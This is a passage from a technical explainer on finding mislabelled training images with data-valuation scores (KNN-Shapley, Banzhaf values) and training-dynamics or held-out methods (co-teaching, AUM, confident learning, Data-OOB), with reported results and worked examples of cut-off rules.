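Each validation image needs its own ranking of the n training images by distance, which takes n distance calculations and one sort. With 50,000 training images, 5,000 validation images and embeddings of 1,024 numbers, that is 250 million distances and 5,000 sorts. A modern graphics card can do this in well under a minute. Truncated Monte Carlo would train up to 50,000 models for a single random order of the training images.

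Jia and colleagues ran their algorithms on up to 10 million data points. The exact method was up to a thousand times faster than Monte Carlo sampling for the same KNN utility. They also found two ways to avoid the full sort:

- **Truncation.** Values shrink with rank, so setting them to zero from rank K* = max(K, 1/ε) onwards changes no value by more than ε. Only the nearest images then need sorting.
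- **Hashing.** Locality-sensitive hashing assigns each embedding a short code, chosen so that similar embeddings usually share one. A search for neighbours then only has to look at images with matching codes. On 10 million photographs from Flickr, this was another 4.6 times faster than the exact method.

Both shortcuts suit small values of K and loose error limits. With ε = 0.1 and K = 5, only the nine training images nearest each validation image get a nonzero value, so 100 validation images cover at most 900 training images. A reviewer who wants to rank a whole dataset needs a much smaller ε. According to Jia and colleagues, hashing then becomes slower than the exact method.

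Some KNN classifiers give nearer images more weight. The recursion fails for these classifiers because the effect of a new image depends on which images are among the K nearest. The exact method from 2019 then takes time proportional to nᴷ, which is too slow for K = 5 and thousands of images. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* gives the first exact algorithm that, after the sort, takes time linear in n for a weighted KNN model.

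### *Scalability vs. Utility*

KNN-Shapley gives exact values for a KNN classifier, but the person cleaning the labels usually wants to train some other model. Wu and colleagues tested whether the values are still useful in that case. For label noise, they repeated Ghorbani and Zou's three set-ups, with the same models for the retraining methods:

| Data | Noise rate | Input to KNN-Shapley |
|---|---|---|
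| Fashion-MNIST | 10% | embeddings from MobileNet, a small network pretrained on ImageNet photographs |
| Flower photographs | 10% | the Inception-V3 embeddings supplied with the data |
| Spam emails | 20% | the supplied features |

KNN-Shapley found the errors fastest in all three, ahead of truncated Monte Carlo, the one-pass gradient version and leave-one-out. All the Shapley methods beat the leave-one-out methods. On Fashion-MNIST, the KNN version of leave-one-out did about as well as random inspection, which its many ties at zero would explain.

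For running time, Wu and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 network as the model to retrain. KNN-Shapley was faster by several orders of magnitude on large training sets. The retraining methods also ran out of time in several of the study's other experiments, which used data values for purposes such as choosing training data:

| Training data | Model | Methods that did not finish | Time allowed |
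|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 face photographs | ResNet-18 | truncated Monte Carlo, one-pass gradient, leave-one-out | 3 hours |
| 10,000 MNIST images | convolutional network | truncated Monte Carlo, one-pass gradient, leave-one-out | 3 hours |
| 2,000 photographs of house numbers | ResNet-18 | truncated Monte Carlo | 48 hours |
| 95,000 Tiny ImageNet photographs | ResNet-18 | truncated Monte Carlo, one-pass gradient, leave-one-out | 24 hours |
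| 1,000 MNIST images | network with three hidden layers | truncated Monte Carlo | 1 week |

KNN-Shapley finds wrong labels well, but it is a poor approximation of the retraining-based Shapley value. In the last experiment in the table, Wu and colleagues estimated the network's Shapley values with a slower sampling method with a guaranteed error bound, and compared the rankings. The rank correlation was 0.08 for KNN-Shapley and 0.024 for the one-pass gradient version, where 1 means identical rankings. When they grouped the images into 100 bands and averaged within each band, KNN-Shapley's correlation rose to 0.22. The test was unusual because some of the training images and all of the validation images had been altered to fool a classifier, and none had flipped labels.

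The correlation is low, so you can't use a KNN-Shapley value to determine how much an image contributes to your own network. This matters less for label cleaning, because a dog labelled "cat" has a different label from the images around it whichever model you train later. KNN-Shapley measures this mismatch directly, with no sampling error and no variation between training runs.

### Threshold KNN-Shapley and results on 50,000 images

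Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Threshold KNN-Shapley*, changed the classifier to use every training image within a fixed distance τ of the validation image, instead of the K nearest, so it needs no sorting. The utility is the share of these neighbours that have the validation image's label, or the accuracy of a random guess if there are no neighbours.

If a test image's neighbours are the training images within distance τ of it, the Shapley value of a training image depends only on its own position and label and on three counts: the number of other training images, how many of them are neighbours, and how many of those neighbours have the test image's label. One pass through the data gives all the values. The method was about 30% faster than KNN-Shapley for large training sets.

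The main motive was privacy. In a market for medical records, for example, the value a patient receives for one record can leak information about other patients' records. Adding random noise to prevent such leaks is easier with three counts than with a long recursion.

For the detection test, Wang and colleagues changed 10% of the training labels to a different class, chosen at random. The images went through a ResNet-50 network pretrained on ImageNet, and the validation set was a tenth the size of the training set. The table gives the AUROC, with the nine tabular datasets averaged:

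| Data | Training examples | KNN-Shapley | Threshold KNN-Shapley | Data Shapley | Data Banzhaf | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.991 | 0.957 | not run | not run | not run |
| MNIST | 50,000 | 0.974 | 0.962 | not run | not run | not run |
| Nine tabular datasets | 2,000 each | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The table has no direct comparison with the retraining methods on images because they would have taken too long. On the tabular data they did no better than guessing, but Wang and colleagues allowed only 10,000 trainings of logistic regression per dataset. With 2,000 examples, that is enough for five complete random orders, so each Data Shapley value is the average of only five marginal contributions, measured on 200 validation examples. In Kwon and Zou's experiments with 200 training examples, Data Shapley was well above chance. This suggests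 that KNN-Shapley is far more effective for a given amount of computation. Even with this small budget, the retraining methods took more than 1,000 times as long as the KNN methods.

The settings K and τ need little tuning. Across the nine tabular datasets, changing K from 1 to 15 moved the AUROC by about 0.02 or less. Changing the threshold τ within the middle of its range had a similarly small effect, but a very strict threshold leaves many validation images without neighbours, and it reduced the AUROC on one dataset from 0.92 to 0.55.

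An AUROC of 0.991 on CIFAR-10 means that, on average, about 400 of the 45,000 clean images rank as more suspect than a given mislabelled one. Wang and Jia's note from the same year reports a much worse result. They also flipped 10% of the labels, and they flagged the 10% of examples with the lowest KNN-Shapley values. F1 was 0.86 on MNIST and 0.68 on Fashion-MNIST, but only 0.18 on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 0.10. The choice of metric doesn't explain the gap, because a ranking that leaves 82% of the errors outside the lowest tenth can't have an AUROC above about 0.93.

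The amount of data probably explains part of the difference. Wang and colleagues write that earlier studies usually valued small subsets, such as 2,000 images from a two-class version of CIFAR-10. With fewer images, the nearest neighbours of a validation image are further away and more likely to belong to another class. The two experiments also measured distance differently. KNN-Shapley is unlikely to reach 0.991 on a few thousand photographs.

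### Banzhaf values, and soft and hard labels

The Banzhaf value needs a different algorithm. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, from May 2026, gives exact algorithms for a hard-label utility, which is closer to ordinary accuracy than the soft-label utility in the recursion above. The soft-label utility is the share of the K nearest images with the right label. The hard-label utility is 1 if the right label is the most common among those K images, and 0 otherwise, including when there is a tie.

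With two classes, an image with the right label can only turn a wrong prediction into a right one, and an image with the wrong label can only do the reverse. An image's Banzhaf value is therefore the share of subsets in which adding it changes the prediction, with a minus sign if its label differs from the validation label. The algorithm for unweighted neighbours counts these subsets without listing them:

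1. Sort the training images by distance from the validation image.
2. Move outwards from the nearest image. At each rank, count the subsets of the images so far that have a given size and a given lead of right labels over wrong ones. A new image is either in a subset or not, so each count is the sum of two earlier counts.
3. Build similar tables from the furthest image inwards, and also keep track of whether the image that a newcomer would push out has the right label.
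4. For each image, combine the counts for nearer and further images to find how many subsets change their prediction when it joins. Divide by 2ⁿ⁻¹.

For problems with more than two classes, the algorithm solves a two-class problem for each wrong class and averages the results. Its running time is proportional to nK². With a ten-hour limit and one validation point, it handled a million training points, while exact hard-label Shapley methods could not finish 10,000. Soft-label KNN-Shapley is faster than both.

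Banzhaf values also give useful information about fewer images. A random half of the training set usually contains several images close to any validation image, so a distant image rarely enters the K nearest. For K = 5, an image at rank 20 enters in about 1% of the subsets, compared with 25% under Shapley weights. Most images further out have Banzhaf values of practically zero, and a wrong label among them goes unnoticed unless another validation image lies nearby.

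The choice between soft and hard labels has a larger effect on detection. Suppose K = 5 and a dog with the wrong label "cat" joins the neighbours of a validation dog, where it pushes out a correctly labelled dog:

| Five nearest labels before | Five nearest labels after | Change in soft-label utility | Change in hard-label utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 dog | 4 dog, 1 cat | −0.2 | 0 |
| 3 dog, 2 cat | 2 dog, 3 cat | −0.2 | −1 |

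Random label noise can affect any image, so most errors lie well inside their true class, as in the first row. Only the soft-label utility responds to them. The hard-label utility responds strongly near the boundary between classes, where one label can decide the prediction.

In the May 2026 paper's detection test, 5% of the training labels were wrong. Here are the F1 scores for the two image datasets, all for unweighted neighbours except the influence function, which uses gradients to approximate the leave-one-out value:

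| Data | Soft-label Shapley | Hard-label Shapley | Hard-label Banzhaf | Influence function | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| MNIST | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.06 |

Soft-label Shapley differs from hard-label Banzhaf in both the utility and the weighting of subsets. Comparing both with the hard-label Shapley column shows that the utility accounts for most of the gap between them. Exact hard-label Shapley also scored below soft-label Shapley on eleven of the twelve datasets tested.

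These scores are rough. Recall is twice precision throughout, so each list of suspects had twice as many images as there were errors. With lists of that length, a perfect ranking scores 0.67 and guessing about 0.07. The recall figures also move in steps that fit about eleven wrong labels per run, so one more detection raises recall by about nine percentage points.

A second experiment in the same paper changed the labels of the lowest-valued images one after another and tracked the accuracy of the KNN classifier. With soft-label Shapley values, accuracy often stayed the same over the first few changes, although many of those images had been mislabelled. With hard-label Banzhaf values, it rose markedly. The images that hard-label values rank lowest are those that change predictions, and some of them have correct labels.

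Soft-label values are better for a reviewer who wants a list of wrong labels, while hard-label values suit one who can check only a few images and wants each check to improve the classifier.

### What the embeddings have to provide

All these methods assume that images of the same class lie close together in the embedding. If an embedding mixes up cats and dogs, correctly labelled dogs end up next to validation cats and receive low values, so the list of suspects includes many images that are merely hard for the pretrained network. The accuracy of the KNN classifier on the validation images is a quick check of this assumption, since the distances are already available. Wang and colleagues suggest the same measure for choosing τ. Wu and colleagues found little difference between five pretrained networks on Fashion-MNIST, but all five were pretrained on ImageNet.

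The network that produces the embeddings must also not have trained on the noisy labels. A network that has memorised a wrong label can place a dog mislabelled as a cat among the cats, where its label agrees with its neighbours and it receives a normal value. Wu and colleagues require features learned from a different dataset for another reason, which applies even when every label is right. The utility of a subset should depend only on its own images, but an embedding trained on the full dataset carries information from the other images too.

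## Scoring images by training loss and held-out predictions

A developer can use a classifier trained on noisy labels to look for errors in those labels. The classifier's prediction for an image depends on the labels of many similar images, so the image's own label is suspect if it disagrees with the prediction. Some scores use predictions made while the model is training on the image, and others use held-out predictions, which come from a model that did not train on it.

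### Loss on the given label

A classifier computes one raw number per class for each image, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The usual training penalty, the cross-entropy loss, depends only on p, the probability of the given label:

loss = −ln(p)

| Probability of the given label | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.02 | 3.9 |

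In a ten-class dataset with 20% random label noise, a wrong label should get a probability near 0.02. Suppose a network has learned how often pictures of dogs carry each label but cannot tell one dog picture from another. It gives every dog picture a probability of 0.8 for "dog" and 0.022 for each other class, so its loss is 0.22 on the correctly labelled dogs and 3.8 on the mislabelled ones. Sorting by loss then separates the two groups perfectly, even though the network trained only on noisy labels.

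### Why the signal appears early and fades

During training, each image pushes the network towards its given label with a strength of 1 − p. Early on, an update from one image also changes the predictions for similar images. In the example above, 36 dogs are labelled "dog" for every dog labelled "cat", so the network first learns to predict "dog" for all of them.

Once the predictions match the label frequencies, the pushes from the correct and wrong labels balance. The network can then reduce its loss further only by memorising the label of each mislabelled dog, using something that distinguishes that picture from the other dogs, such as a detail of the background. When the predicted probability p of the wrong label reaches 0.9, the loss on that image is 0.11, the same as for many clean images.

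Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) plotted the effect on MNIST in *Co-teaching*. An ordinary network's test accuracy climbed to a very high level, then fell as training went on. It averaged 94.1% with 20% random label noise and 66.1% with 50% over the last ten of 200 epochs (passes through the data).

### The small-loss rule

The small-loss rule treats the images with the lowest loss as clean and ignores the rest. Han and colleagues built it into the training of two networks, which have the same design but different starting weights:

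1. Take a batch of 128 images. Each network computes its loss on all of them.
2. Each network selects the share R of the batch on which its loss is lowest.
3. Each network updates its weights using only the images that the other one selected.
4. After each epoch T, set R = 1 − τ · min(T/10, 1), where τ is the noise rate.

With 20% noise, R falls from 1 to 0.8 over the first ten epochs, after which each network selects about 102 images per batch. R starts at 1 because the networks do not memorise wrong labels in the first epochs, so training on every image is safe then. The exchange in step 3 matters because a network that chose its own training images would keep reinforcing its early mistakes, while two networks with different starting weights tend to make different mistakes.

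On CIFAR-10 with 20% noise, test accuracy rose from 76.3% with ordinary training to 82.3% with co-teaching. With 50% noise it rose from 48.9% to 74.0%. Han and colleagues also found that a larger share of the selected images had correct labels than in ordinary batches.

The method needs an estimate of the noise rate, τ. Han and colleagues tested how much a bad estimate matters by varying τ on MNIST with 50% noise. Accuracy was 75.9% with τ at half the true rate, 91.3% at the true rate, and 98.6% at 1.25 times the true rate. At 1.5 times the true rate, the networks ignored three quarters of each batch and accuracy fell to 79.4%. A moderate overestimate is therefore safer than an underestimate, at least on these easy images.

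Co-teaching produces a classifier rather than a list of possibly mislabelled images. A reviewer can still use its small-loss rule by training for a few epochs, sorting the images by loss and checking those with the highest loss first. It is hard to know when to stop training, because the network has high losses on many clean images after too few epochs and memorises the wrong labels after too many.

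### Averaging the margin over training

The area under the margin, or AUM, avoids choosing one epoch by averaging over many. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, start from the margin, which is the logit of the given label y minus the largest logit of any other class. At epoch t it is

M(t) = z_y(t) − max z_j(t), over all classes j other than y

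and the AUM is its average over the T epochs recorded:

AUM = [M(1) + M(2) + … + M(T)] / T

A negative margin means that the network predicts a different class. Here are invented margins for two images labelled "dog", one of which shows a bird and the other a dog of an uncommon breed:

| Epoch | Bird labelled "dog" | Uncommon dog |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| 2 | −2.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | −1.7 | 1.0 |
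| 4 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Average (AUM) | −0.9 | 0.65 |

By epoch 4 the network has memorised the bird's wrong label, and the two margins are close. The averages still differ clearly, because other birds pulled the network towards "bird" for most of training. Pleiss and colleagues saw this in real training on CIFAR images, where the margins of a clean and a mislabelled image crossed several times but their running averages stayed apart after the first few epochs.

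An AUM of zero is a poor cut-off. With 40% noise on CIFAR-100, up to 40% of the clean images had a negative AUM. Pleiss and colleagues instead create images that are certainly mislabelled and use them as a yardstick:

1. Pick N/(c + 1) of the N training images at random, where c is the number of classes, and give them the label of a new class that does not exist. With 45,000 images and ten classes, this is about 4,090 images.
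2. Train the network, with an extra output for the fake class, until the training schedule first lowers the learning rate. This is roughly halfway through a normal run, before the network memorises most errors.
3. Find the AUM that 99% of the fake-class images do not exceed.
4. Flag every other image whose AUM is at or below that value.
5. Repeat with a different set of fake-class images, to score the ones used in the first run.

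The two half-length runs together cost about as much as one normal training run.

A calculation with ideal predictions explains why this yardstick suits random label noise. The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Take ten classes, 40% wrong labels and a network that has learned the label frequencies without memorising anything:

| Image of a bird | Probability of its label | Probability of "bird" | Margin |
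|---|---|---|---|
| With the fake label | 0.09 | 0.55 | −1.8 |
| With a random wrong label | 0.04 | 0.55 | −2.6 |
| Labelled "dog", if annotators mistake birds only for dogs | 0.36 | 0.55 | −0.4 |

Randomly mislabelled images have lower margins than the images given fake labels, so the method flags them. When mislabelled images from a class always get the same wrong label, their margins are higher and the method can miss them. With this second kind of noise, Pleiss and colleagues found high precision and recall at 20% noise, but low recall at 30% and 40%.

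The method was tested with random label noise on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes). Its precision and recall were both at least 90% at high noise rates, and the hardest cases were CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet at low noise rates. On CIFAR-10 with 20% noise, removing the flagged images and retraining cut the network's test error from 25.0% to 9.8%, close to the 9.0% of a network trained only on the clean images.

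The method also flags correctly labelled images. On CIFAR-100 without added noise, it flagged 13% of the training images. If the training labels are about as bad as the test labels, an estimated 5.85% of which are wrong, more than half of the flagged images had correct labels. Removing all the flagged images still reduced the test error from 33.0% to 31.8%, but a reviewer looking for wrong labels would have spent much of the time on images that are merely ambiguous.

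An average also discards the shape of the curve. In *Learning from Training Dynamics*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2023) recorded the probability a classifier gave to each image's label at every epoch, and trained a small network to recognise mislabelled images from these curves. They trained it on CIFAR-100 with injected label errors and applied it to other datasets without retraining. On Caltech-256, a set of object photographs, the probabilities of wrong labels were lower on average than those of correct labels and varied more, especially in the second half of training. The classifier had probably memorised some wrong labels by then but not others.

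The gain over AUM was small. A network trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% noise reached 91.1% test accuracy after the flagged images were removed, compared with 90.2% for AUM. On CIFAR-100, the two methods performed almost equally at 20% noise, and AUM did slightly better at 40%.

### Confident learning

A model that never trained on an image cannot have memorised its label. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, use held-out predictions for this reason, and their method also estimates how many images of each class carry each wrong label:

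1. Split the training images into four parts. Train a network on three parts and compute class probabilities for the images in the fourth. Repeat until every image has held-out probabilities.
2. For each class j, set a threshold t_j equal to the average probability of class j over all images labelled j.
3. For each image, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are any, count the image under the most probable one.

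The result is a table of counts, which Northcutt and colleagues call the confident joint:

C[i][j] = the number of images labelled i for which p_j ≥ t_j, and p_j is the largest of the probabilities that reach their thresholds

The images suspected of being mislabelled are those counted under a class j that differs from their label i. Step 1 is essential because, as *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision* (2023) points out, the probabilities would be over-confident without cross-validation.

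Suppose the thresholds are 0.8 for "dog", 0.6 for "fox" and 0.4 for "cat":

| Given label | Held-out probabilities | Classes that reach their threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| fox | dog 0.85, fox 0.10, cat 0.05 | dog | suspect, probably a dog |
| fox | dog 0.70, fox 0.25, cat 0.05 | none | not counted |
| dog | dog 0.50, cat 0.45, fox 0.05 | cat | suspect, probably a cat |

A simpler rule would flag every image whose most probable class differs from its label. It would flag the second image and miss the third. This model tends to give high probabilities to dogs and low ones to cats, so 0.70 is weak evidence for a dog and 0.45 is good evidence for a cat. The thresholds correct for this tendency.

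Wrong labels in the training data also lower the thresholds, which leaves room for imperfect predictions. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, 20% random label noise and ideal predictions. Of the images labelled "dog", 80% are dogs, and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.8 for "dog". It gives the other 20% a probability of 0.022. The threshold for "dog" is the average, 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.022, or about 0.64. A dog labelled "cat" also has a probability of 0.8 for "dog", so the method still catches it if the model underestimates that probability by as much as 0.15. Northcutt and colleagues proved that the method finds all the wrong labels and no others when prediction errors stay within limits of this kind.

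The counts also give an estimate of the number of errors. If 1,000 images are labelled "fox", and the table includes 600 of them, 60 of which are under "dog", then an estimated 100 of the 1,000 are dogs. Two variants of the method use this estimate to decide how many images to flag. One flags the images in each class with the lowest probability for their given label. The other flags images separately for each pair of classes, so in this example it flags the 100 images labelled "fox" with the largest p_dog − p_fox. A stricter variant flags only the images that both select.

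On CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, the basic method had a precision of 67%, a recall of 86% and an F1 of 0.75. The other variants scored between 0.76 and 0.78. The wrong labels were random, but some classes were more likely than others to receive them, so the results may not carry over exactly to uniform noise. Cross-validation took about an hour, and finding the errors took less than a minute.

Northcutt and colleagues also applied the method to the ImageNet training photographs without adding noise. Human checkers reviewed a random sample of 500 flagged images and found that 58% had a wrong label, showed more than one object or belonged to classes that overlap. The largest count in the table was 645, for images labelled "projectile" that the method assigned to "missile". A large count for one pair of classes can therefore result from a badly defined class as well as from careless annotation.

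### Data-OOB

Cross-validation gives one held-out prediction per image, and Data-OOB gives hundreds. Kwon and Zou (2023), in *Data-OOB*, obtain them from bagging, a standard way to combine many simple models:

1. Draw n images at random from the n training images, putting each one back before the next draw. Some images come up several times and others not at all.
2. Train a simple model on the sample.
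3. Repeat this B times.
4. For each image, take the models whose samples left it out, and compute the share of them that predict its given label.

Let w(b, i) be the number of times image i occurs in sample b, and let f_b be the model trained on that sample. Then:

Data-OOB(i) = (number of models with w(b, i) = 0 and f_b(x_i) = y_i) / (number of models with w(b, i) = 0)

"OOB" means "out-of-bag" and refers to the examples that a sample leaves out. On average they make up about 37% of the data (*A Machine Learning Alternative to P-values*, 2017). Kwon and Zou used 800 decision trees, so about 295 trees predict a label for each example. If six of them predict the given label, the example's score is 0.02.

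Data-OOB, which Kwon and Zou published as a data valuation method, is a held-out prediction score. It doesn't compute marginal contributions or measure utility on a validation set. A Shapley value measures how much an image improves the model, while Data-OOB measures how well models trained on other images predict its label. A clear photograph of a dog in a dataset full of dogs has a Shapley value close to zero, because the model performs about as well without it, but its Data-OOB score is close to 1. A correctly labelled photograph of a rare breed can have a low Data-OOB score even if training on it would improve the model.

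The paper proves that Data-OOB ranks two examples in the same order as an influence function does, if their influences differ enough. The influence function measures how fast the average out-of-bag accuracy changes when one example gets more weight. That average includes the example's own score, which weakens the link.

Data-OOB is fast because it reuses models already trained for bagging. It took less than 2.25 hours on a single processor for a million examples with 100 features. With 100,000 examples and ten features, it was 54 times faster than KNN-Shapley, but the validation set in that comparison grew with the training set, which slows only KNN-Shapley. Kwon and Zou tested detection only on tabular data, where Data-OOB had the highest F1 on eight of twelve datasets with 1,000 examples. To use it on images, a developer can train the simple models on embeddings.

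Kwon and Zou acknowledge that duplicates are a weakness. If a mislabelled image has a copy with the same wrong label, a model can train on the copy and predict the wrong label for the original. Confident learning has the same problem when the copies fall into different parts of the split. Copies rarely share a wrong label under random label noise, because each gets its label independently. With ten classes and 20% noise, a copy of a mislabelled image has the same wrong label about 2% of the time. Shared wrong labels are more likely when a script has collected the same picture and caption from several websites.

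### No clean validation set

Unlike Shapley and Banzhaf values, these four methods don't need a clean validation set in their basic form. They rely instead on the correct label being the most common one among similar images.

| Method | Training required | Had the model trained on the image? | Other input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-loss rule (co-teaching) | two networks | yes | estimate of the noise rate |
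| AUM | two half-length runs | yes | none |
| Confident learning | four networks, each on three quarters of the data | no | none |
| Data-OOB | hundreds of simple models | no | none |

AUM, confident learning and Data-OOB can work from the noisy dataset alone, though the user still has to choose a network and its training settings. Han and colleagues suggest inferring an unknown noise rate from a validation set, which would give up the advantage of needing only the noisy data. With Data-OOB, the user also has to choose the cut-off for flagging an image. Some methods find a cut-off by fitting a mixture of two distributions to the losses, and Pleiss and colleagues compared AUM with these.

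### Loss functions that disregard suspect labels

Even with held-out predictions, the model that judges an image has trained on other images with wrong labels, and they make it less accurate. Cross-entropy makes this worse, because the images that fit their labels worst have the strongest effect on training. Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Hard Samples, Bad Labels*, tested two loss functions that reduce or remove this effect, called Blurry Loss and Piecewise-zero Loss. Generalised cross-entropy, an earlier alternative, weakens it less drastically. With typical settings, the four compare like this:

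| Loss function | Formula | Loss at p = 0.9 | Loss at p = 0.02 | Effect of an image with p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −ln(p) | 0.11 | 3.9 | strong push towards its label |
| Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | (1 − p^q) / q | 0.10 | 1.3 | weaker push towards its label |
| Blurry, γ = 0.6 | −p^γ · ln(p) | 0.10 | 0.37 | push away from its label |
| Piecewise-zero, c = 0.06 | −ln(p) if p > c, otherwise 0 | 0.11 | 0 | none |

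Blurry Loss reverses the direction of training when p is below e^(−1/γ), which is 0.19 here. Piecewise-zero Loss ignores every image whose p is below the cut-off c. It needs one epoch of ordinary cross-entropy first, because an untrained network with 100 classes gives each class a probability of about 0.01, so a cut-off of 0.02 would exclude nearly the whole dataset.

All the experiments used images. The main ones added 10% to 40% random label noise to MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For the CIFAR datasets, Pellegrino and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet, trained it for ten more epochs and applied confident learning with five-part cross-validation. These are the F1 scores, averaged over 20 runs:

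| Data | Noise rate | Cross-entropy | Generalised cross-entropy | Blurry | Piecewise-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.740 | 0.773 | 0.787 | 0.794 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 0.773 | 0.858 | 0.860 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 0.769 | 0.909 | 0.912 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 0.503 | 0.485 | 0.507 | 0.510 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 0.628 | 0.652 | 0.661 | 0.667 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 0.712 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.801 |

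Replacing cross-entropy clearly helped, especially at higher noise rates, but generalised cross-entropy gave most of the same gain. The new functions beat it by at most 0.021 on CIFAR-10 and 0.025 on CIFAR-100. That difference may come from tuning, because Pellegrino and colleagues reported the best setting of γ or c for each dataset and noise rate but kept the older functions at their recommended settings. Users could not choose settings this way, because computing F1 requires knowing which labels are wrong. On CIFAR-100 with 10% noise, the best score, 0.520, came from focal loss, an older function that gives extra weight to badly fitted images.

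The new functions also had the highest F1 scores on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with human annotation errors. With AUM in place of confident learning, the results on CIFAR-100 were mixed:

| Noise rate | AUM with cross-entropy | AUM with Blurry | AUM with Piecewise-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.745 | 0.759 | 0.882 |
| 20% | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.890 |
| 30% | 0.902 | 0.908 | 0.891 |
| 40% | 0.920 | 0.926 | 0.886 |

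Piecewise-zero Loss helped a lot at 10% noise but did harm at 30% and 40%. Its cut-off was the same in every row, although the best cut-off for confident learning rose with the noise rate. AUM scored well above confident learning throughout, but the comparison isn't like for like because the AUM experiments used a different network, trained for 150 epochs instead of ten. Each AUM run took about 2.5 hours, compared with about ten minutes for confident learning.

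### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with probability 0.8 are correct. Models trained on unbalanced data often give rare classes probabilities that are too low, which makes correctly labelled examples of those classes look mislabelled.

In *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, Chibane, George and colleagues (2025) corrected the model's probabilities before computing the scores. They used a small held-out set to fit a function that converts these probabilities into observed frequencies. The function was either a step function that never decreases (isotonic regression) or an S-shaped curve with two parameters (Platt scaling).

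One study tested four scores: AUM, small loss, the average held-out probability of the given label, and the share of held-out models that predict the given label. The last is essentially Data-OOB. The study used a linear classifier on 19 datasets of tables and text, with no images. The wrong labels came from hand-written rules rather than random noise. For example, one rule marks a film review as positive if it contains the word "pleasant".

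For each score, Chibane and colleagues removed the most suspect examples, trained a new classifier on the rest and measured its loss on clean test data. This is how isotonic regression compared with no calibration:

| Score | Datasets with lower test loss | Equal | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUM | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| Small loss | 14 | 2 | 3 |
| Average held-out probability | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| Share of held-out models | 13 | 3 | 3 |

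Some gains were large, as on a set of Amazon reviews, where the test loss with AUM fell from 0.58 to 0.34. Removing exactly the mislabelled examples would have given 0.33. Calibration also stopped the detectors from removing examples of rare classes faster than examples of other classes. A simpler correction from Kuan and Mueller, which shifts the probabilities so that every class has the same average, made no difference to AUM or small loss on any dataset.

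These results are for the final classifier, and Chibane and colleagues did not report how many wrong labels each detector found. They also used clean validation data to choose the training settings and the share of examples to remove, and used half of that data for calibration. When the calibration labels were as noisy as the training labels, the test losses were spread evenly above and below the uncalibrated results, so the average benefit of calibration largely disappeared.

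A clean calibration set can be small, since the gains began with a few dozen examples and levelled off with hundreds. On a balanced image dataset such as CIFAR-10, calibration probably has less to correct because no class is rare. The per-class thresholds in confident learning compensate for some of the same bias without clean labels.

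## Turning a ranking into a list of suspect labels

The best place to cut a ranking depends on how much the scores of clean and mislabelled images overlap, and on what happens to the flagged images.

### Seven cut-offs on one ranking

Take 1,000 training images, 100 of them with wrong labels. Suppose the Shapley values of the clean images follow a bell curve centred on 0.001, and those of the mislabelled images follow one centred on −0.001, both with a standard deviation of 0.001. The values then add up to 0.8, which fits a classifier whose accuracy rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The AUROC is 0.92, so the detector is good, but the two curves overlap. Here is what different cut-offs produce on average:

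| Cut-off rule | Images flagged | Wrong labels found | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 50 (inspection budget) | 50 | 39 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Mixture model, probability of a wrong label above 0.5 | 62 | 46 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Lowest 10% (the true noise rate) | 100 | 61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Below the centre of the lower k-means cluster | 170 | 77 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
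| Lowest 20% (noise rate guessed too high) | 200 | 81 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Below zero | 227 | 84 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Whole lower k-means cluster | 427 | 95 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.36 |

The ranking never changes, yet F1 runs from 0.36 to 0.61.

If you know the noise rate η, you can flag the ηn lowest-valued of the n images. The list then has as many images as there are errors, so precision, recall and F1 are equal. No other cut-off on this ranking has a noticeably higher F1. Experimenters can use this rule because they inject the noise themselves. Wang and Jia (2022) used it with 10% noise on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images and a neural network. F1 was 0.22 for Banzhaf, 0.152 for Shapley and 0.086 for leave-one-out, compared with 0.10 for guessing.

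With a real dataset, η has to be estimated, for example by checking a random sample. Ten wrong labels among 100 random images are compatible with any noise rate between about 5% and 18%, so a small sample gives only a rough estimate. In the example, guessing 5% or 20% instead of 10% lowers F1 by a similar amount, but the 20% list contains twice as many mislabelled images as the 5% list.

**Values below zero.** Flagging every image with a negative value doesn't require knowing the noise rate. It assumes that clean images help the model and wrong labels hurt it, and that the estimates are precise enough to get the sign right. In the example, 143 of the 227 images below zero have correct labels. An image with a value of exactly zero has a 10% chance of being mislabelled, the same as an image picked at random, because the two curves are equally high there. At −0.002 the chance is 86%.

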